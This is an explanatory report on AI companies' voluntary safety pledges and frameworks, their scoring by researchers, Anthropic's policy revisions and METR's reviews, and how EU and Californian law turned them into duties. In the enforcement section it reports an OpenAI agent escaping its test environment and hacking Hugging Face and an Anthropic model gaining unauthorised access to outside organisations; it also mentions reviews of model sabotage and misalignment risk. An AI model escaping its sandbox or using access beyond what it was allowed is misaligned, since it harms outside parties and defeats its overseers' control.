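Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the White House's wording for each. They split the red-teaming pledge, for example, into three items: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of every risk on the White House's list. They split the pledge on public reporting into seven items and the one on rewards for reporting flaws into two.

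The researchers then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each item by 31 December 2024, which meant 480 decisions. They accepted only what a company had published about itself, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and journalism. They searched by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find documents they had missed. If an item concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, which they took to be o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had met the item, and 0 if they fell short or the researchers found none.

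Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four researchers then settled the remaining cases together. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% substantial agreement, but if each scorer awarded a point about half the time, they would have agreed on about half the items by chance. The result is therefore only about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the commitments.

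A company's overall score is the number of items it met divided by 30. OpenAI met 25 and scored 83.3%. Anthropic followed with 80.0%, Google with 76.7%, Microsoft with 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. IBM scored 53.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four items, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average is 53.3% in the body of the published paper and 54% in its abstract.

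Because every item counts equally, public reporting counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws. Weighting the eight commitments equally would lower the average to 49%.

The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies earned points for membership itself on two items about sharing information, but leaving out those items narrows the gap only from 34 percentage points to 30. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%.

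Scores differed even more between commitments. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%, but half of them received full marks automatically because they had no flagship model that made audio or images. The others averaged about 84%. Average scores were 64% for public reporting, 35% for red-teaming and 34% for rewarding people who report flaws. Without all the automatic points, the overall average would be just under 50%.

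Results varied widely between individual items. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also promotes their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a continuing arrangement to share non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. No company met the item on helping citizens understand AI.

### Working out the score for model weights

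The lowest score was for protecting model weights. This commitment had three items, and the published headline result comes from the following points.

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited by job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
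| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Eleven others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points (17%). Anthropic, for example, described controls that require two people to approve sensitive actions and mentioned an insider risk programme. It lost the third point because its account of access controls didn't specifically cover model weights. Meta said it intended to put protections in place but gave no evidence that it had.

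The body of the paper gives a different average, 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which receives all three points by default in the Wang and colleagues preprint's item scores because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. This raises the total from 8 to 11 points out of 48 and leaves ten companies with zero instead of eleven. The abstracts of both versions use 17% and eleven zeros, which makes more sense for measuring how many companies had shown that they protect weights. Excluding Palantir would be better still, and would give 8 out of 45, or 18%.

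### Disclosure and conduct

The study measured what companies had disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. The results therefore do not mean that companies kept about half their promises.

Suppose that companies carry out a share *c* of the items and publish adequate evidence for a share *d* of those. If nobody receives credit for something it did not do, then

score = *c* × *d*.

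A score of 17% could mean that companies did 17% of what they promised on model weight security and documented all of it, or that they did 85% and documented a fifth of that. It is impossible to tell which from the public evidence. Companies have a legitimate reason to disclose little, since a detailed account of their defences might help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that because at least one company met each item, the others could probably disclose more without harm.

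A score of zero does not always mean that a company did nothing. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that they covered the required kinds of risk. Apple described both manual and automated red-teaming but received no point for the same reason. The researchers had reason to be strict, because without that information an outsider can't tell whether a company tested for serious risks such as biological weapons or only for minor ones such as rude answers.

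The sixth commitment differs from the others because it was itself a promise to publish. Only five of the 16 companies met the item on safety evaluations, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. These findings are the study's best evidence of broken promises, but they are open to dispute. The researchers gave credit for safety evaluations only if the evaluations covered severe risks such as weapons or child safety, which is somewhat stricter than the White House's wording. Some of the models may also have been out of scope. Microsoft's flagship in the study was Phi-4, a small model that was arguably no more powerful than the best ones on the market in July 2023.

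High scores can also be misleading. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A company's own description of its security may also be exaggerated or out of date.

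A high score also doesn't mean that the pledge changed anything. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019, and two of Meta's points, for work on climate change and education, rest on pages from 2022. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. The Responsible Care study used emissions reports, but AI companies filed nothing similar, so nobody can make the same comparison for the White House pledges. The first signatories' higher scores are also weak evidence of an effect, because the White House approached the leading developers first, and those companies had larger safety teams and more practice at writing technical reports.

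Wang and colleagues describe a smaller inquiry from July 2024, in which the *MIT Technology Review* journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and on reporting, which roughly matches the scores. Because her evidence also came from the companies, the agreement between the two inquiries does little to establish what happened inside them.

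### Recommendations and later pledges

Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A wide goal like "protect children" could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use a chatbot, and a company that does one may neglect the other. They also want governments to tailor commitments to the companies signing them, since a promise to guard model weights means little for a company that does not develop models. Above all, they want companies to publish what they have done. They suggest that companies report on each promise six months after signing and explain what they would have done anyway.

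Wang and colleagues find some, but not all, of their recommendations in a White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse, which includes AI-generated sexual images shared without consent. The pledge set different tasks for Meta and Microsoft according to the platforms they run, instead of giving every signatory the same list. The White House announced it in September 2024, before the study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the change.

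Companies can also make their promises easier to check without waiting for a government. By May 2024, nine of the 16 companies had signed the Seoul commitments too, and their promises increasingly overlapped. Anthropic published a page listing each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken to meet them. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other developers. Outsiders can investigate the specific claims on such a page, although Anthropic decides which actions to list.

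## 2024 to 2026: company safety frameworks and their revision

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The companies also agreed to say in advance when they would stop developing or deploying a model, which the earlier commitments to the White House had not included.

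According to the UK government's press release, each framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that threshold. If a company could not do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

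There was already some reason to doubt that the companies would keep their commitments. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

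### Who delivered

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu. The chipmaker Nvidia and three smaller developers, 01.AI, Magic and Minimax, joined later. The group was far more international than the one that signed the White House commitments, and it included Chinese companies.

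Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Paris deadline approached, while others published at the last moment. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris during the summit, lists first frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, along with one from xAI. The xAI document was a draft, and the company said it would finish a revised version within three months but did not publish one until August 2025.

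By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without saying how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

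Some published frameworks also did not meet the Seoul terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each of the 12 frameworks contains. Three of these elements match the central Seoul promises: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three. Amazon and xAI, for example, gave conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

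No signatory faced any obvious penalty for missing the deadline. The governments that had set it were losing interest in AI safety, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute observes that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks.

### How a safety framework works

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Most frameworks have the same four parts. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how these parts work together.

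The company begins by defining a capability threshold, something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protections. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

It then evaluates the model. Nobody can test the threshold directly, since that would mean helping amateurs build a weapon, so developers use substitutes such as written plans, questions for experts and simulated laboratory tasks. In one of Anthropic's trials, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, so the uplift was

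63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5.

A good plan is still some way from a working weapon, and deciding how much uplift is too much takes judgement. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, since a model may look harmless if they give it no tools or accept its first refusal. Seven of the 12 frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

The safeguards that the company has tied to the threshold come next. Some, such as filters that block dangerous conversations about biology, limit what users can get from the model. Others protect the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters.

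The final step is deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. A less cautious company could have read the same ambiguous trial result the other way without breaking a similarly designed framework, because the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to sell the model.

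### One risk, five thresholds

The frameworks are similar in outline but differ in what triggers them. The table compares five companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons at the end of 2025. Several also cover chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since replaced its version.

| Company | Whom the model would help | What they could do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with, for example, a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | None in the definition |
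| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause more harm, at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Do complex laboratory work towards a known weapon | What they could do without the model |
| xAI | Any user | Get answers to at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | None |

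The differences in the last column could lead companies to classify the same model differently. For example, a new model might be able to coach a biology graduate through making a known pathogen when a rival's free model can already do the same. OpenAI would count the new model as dangerous, because nobody had such help in 2021. Google DeepMind would probably agree if the likely harm were large enough. Meta might not, since METR quotes it as defining thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and the graduate could use the rival's model instead. Anthropic's wording requires the help to be significant, so the answer would depend on what that help is compared with.

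xAI's test concerns something else. It measures how often the finished product answers forbidden questions, not what the underlying model knows. A very dangerous model passes if it refuses 96 questions in every 100. This makes the test easy to check, but it gives no warning about what a thief could do with the weights.

The companies also listed different risks. Google DeepMind covered harmful manipulation, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not list, while Meta's framework was limited to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. The same model could already face strict safeguards at one company and light ones at another, though this was not regulatory fragmentation in the strict sense, because the companies were under no legal obligation. Laws requiring companies to write frameworks came in 2025, but they do not remove these differences if each company still sets its own thresholds.

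### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that holds back a risky model loses customers to competitors that don't. Wildeford compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The companies would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each gains by being less careful than the rest.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its framework saying it might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

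The clause has some logic, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding the same help. A public rule is also more honest than quietly ignoring a promise under pressure. But the clause ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 on some scale and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If every company adopted the clause, one careless release could lead the whole industry to lower its safeguards to just above 3. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

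Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to another change in the same revision. OpenAI had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, and had left the change out of its published list of changes.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic went further in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

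Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains a general promise of that kind. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't. It then lists Anthropic's own commitments: a "roadmap" of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of some of those reports. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic would still consider delaying a model, but in narrower circumstances, which depend partly on whether it is ahead of its rivals.

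Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had acted slowly, and some protections the policy would have required for later models, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind the company unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

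These reasons are plausible, but the original promise was meant for exactly these conditions, since a commitment to pause is most valuable when stopping is expensive and rivals carry on. Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that, without sharp thresholds, danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

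Anthropic's revised policy expanded its public reporting but weakened its promise to stop. The company's second risk report under the new policy, published in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. One blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests, and rated the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably as a result. A company with less extensive reporting requirements might not have disclosed the gap.

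But the terms kept changing. Anthropic had issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new definitions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new definitions more specific than the old ones, which should make them easier to apply. He also thinks it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main risks it assessed. Frequent revision may well improve a framework, but it also means that critics must work out which version applied at the time before they can hold a company to it.

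### Late and missing safety documents

Most disputes in 2025 were about whether companies published their test results when they released a model, a simpler issue than thresholds. Developers usually publish them in a document called a system card or model card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, describing the release as experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later, on the same day as its overdue safety framework. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which is unusual between competitors.

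Each dispute was over a definition. Nobody had settled whether an "experimental" model that the public can use counts as released, or who decides that a model is not at the frontier. Even a few weeks' delay in publishing safety tests matters, because outsiders cannot object to a weak test until they have seen it, and by then many people are already using the model.

### What outside graders have found

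Two outside organisations have graded the companies, and neither gave high marks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on published evidence and the companies' survey answers. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all scored in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people.

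SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared the 12 published frameworks with risk management practice in other dangerous industries, using 65 criteria. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practice already followed by any of its competitors on each point. Much of the shortfall therefore does not come from unsolved technical problems.

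Both organisations chose their own criteria and, like the researchers who scored the 2023 pledges, gave credit mostly for what companies wrote down.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since 2025, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, sometimes with access to evidence that the public cannot see. In October 2025, it examined a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and found that Anthropic was justified, on balance, in removing some passages from the public version (METR, 2025).

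METR (2026) was less satisfied with Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI that automates AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys unreliably.

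The terms of these reviews matter as much as the findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, but not the unreleased models themselves. The speed-up matters because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone outside can follow. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the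 threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for it. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than, say, more computing power.

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore literally consistent with that indicator, by a margin of 1.5%, but "roughly 2" would have been more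 informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and adds that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

METR published its wider findings on the same day, 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in October 2026.

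These figures do not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The interval includes values above and below 2. Also, the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR used the rate over a 19-month period that included a slow stretch. A faster baseline would give a smaller factor. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

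Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the race that Anthropic says it fears, but withholding them also protects the company's commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much each motive counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

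METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the removals affected METR's findings. Without that right, the public would not have known that evidence was missing. But Anthropic had chosen to give METR access, could refuse individual requests, and decided what readers would see.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis. The choice of document matters because American securities law makes a company liable to investors for a false statement in such a filing, while no comparable law obliged Anthropic to adopt the threshold.

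## 2025 and 2026: voluntary frameworks become legal duties in Europe, California and New York

Since January 2026, California has required Anthropic to publish a safety framework and follow it, though no law set the company's threshold. The European Union introduced related duties in August 2025, and New York's take effect in January 2027. All three regimes build on the safety frameworks that developers began writing voluntarily in 2023, which makes them the strongest evidence against the claim that voluntary commitments fragment regulation.

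California's legislature openly borrowed from voluntary practice in SB 53. The law's opening findings state that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Legislators thus cited the voluntary practice as a reason to act, contrary to the forestalling argument's prediction that they would cite it as a reason to wait.

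The voluntary pledges had been less orderly than the laws that followed. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports complaints from the Paris summit of February 2025. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of Silo AI, thought voluntary commitments helped bridge the gap between practice and legislation but were also "yet another complexity" for developers. Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface objected that companies' published frameworks contained too much language like "we may decide", and wanted to put the commitments into law.

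### How the European code works

The AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the amended text, lists four that apply to all of them. Each provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

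Systemic risk means, roughly, that a model is capable enough to cause harm across the whole European market. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 also requires the provider of such a model to conduct adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

These articles leave much undefined. Article 55, for example, requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity but does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and more than a thousand organisations took part in what Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, called a "co-regulatory and participatory exercise".

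The code has three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, a company agrees to obey websites' machine-readable instructions not to copy them, to limit output that infringes copyright, and to give rightsholders a way to complain. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, and it resembles the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul.

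A signatory preparing such a model works through the safety chapter roughly as follows.

1. It writes a framework that sets out its risk thresholds in advance, and sends it to the AI Office.
2. It looks for systemic risks, including at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.
3. It tests the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
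4. It compares the results with its thresholds. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds it back.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report that justifies the decision to release.
6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments. The main change is that a regulator now sees its reasoning and can challenge it.

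### The legal effect of following the code

Article 53(4) offers providers three ways to show that they meet their duties, and Article 55(2) repeats them for models with systemic risk.

| Route | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Follow a code of practice | The provider "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists |
| Follow a harmonised European standard | The law presumes that the provider complies, as far as the standard covers the duty |
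| Neither | The provider must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess |

Only the standard creates a legal presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code has a recognised way of making its case, but the Commission can still conclude that it broke the Act. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an early legal commentary, warns companies that following the code brings no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms this. Its Recital 41 says the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant the presumption. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, but this one matches the wording of the articles.

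Signing a code does not by itself prove compliance, since the articles refer to following one. Departing from the code is not automatically illegal either, but a signatory that ignored one of its measures would need to show that it had met the underlying duty another way.

Signing still has practical advantages. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine, though the article doesn't specify a discount. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny as well as smaller fines.

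The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that declines to sign the code compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the guidelines do show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

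### Who signed and who refused

The code had 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's later list has 21, still including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The firms no longer listed are much smaller. One of them, Accexible, was still on the list in April 2026. No major Chinese developer has signed.

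Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the code normally requires companies to use outside evaluators and the Act doesn't. Meta could still comply with the Act in some other way, but it would have to justify the methods it chose.

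xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, said that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. The company thus accepted the chapter closest to what it had already promised in Seoul, and rejected rules on a subject that neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2023 White House commitments had covered. One company's choice is slim evidence, but it is what one would expect if earlier pledges make later rules easier to accept.

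According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, although the prospect of closer scrutiny puts some pressure on companies that refuse.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Instead, the AI Office discussed risk management with developers in "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as its first choice even after 2 August 2026. If they are not enough, the Commission can use formal powers, which include demanding information, obtaining access to a model, ordering a company to reduce a risk, and withdrawing a model from the market.

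The AI Office used the mildest of these powers within three weeks. It sent its first requests to providers in general and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

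Euractiv noted that the requests came weeks after a series of cybersecurity incidents at leading AI developers. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

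In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Under the voluntary White House commitments, by contrast, researchers could only give a company a score of zero when it provided too little evidence.

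Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that it is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", which could exempt an unreleased model that escapes during a test. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The answer may depend largely on whether the model was already on sale in Europe. If the exemption applies, the Act has a gap at the stage when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

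Accounts of the first four months describe requests and warnings, but no fines or recalls. That is a short time for a new regulator, and the AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

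### What the digital omnibus changed

The digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, became law in July 2026. It left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the Commission's power to enforce them largely unchanged, but it removed one way of turning the code into law. The original Article 56(6), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The new version only lets the Commission assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, so the Commission can no longer use Article 56(6) to extend the code to companies that refused to sign it.

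The larger changes concern high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. Most of the rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026. The omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and gave AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. Legislators said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, the EU has enforceable rules for the most powerful models but lacks many of the rules for everyday uses that affect people's jobs and loans.

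Some amendments reduce fragmentation within the EU. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so 27 national authorities will not each supervise the same chatbot. The omnibus also lets the Commission limit duties that repeat equivalent safety rules for particular products. Another amendment tightens the law. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them.

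### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

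A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the dangers of models that only its own staff use. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a type the law specifies.

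Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved in them. These rules might have settled some of the 2025 disputes over late model cards, because they set a deadline and because the law's coverage depends mainly on computing power, which leaves a company less room to decide that its own model is not a frontier one.

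Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

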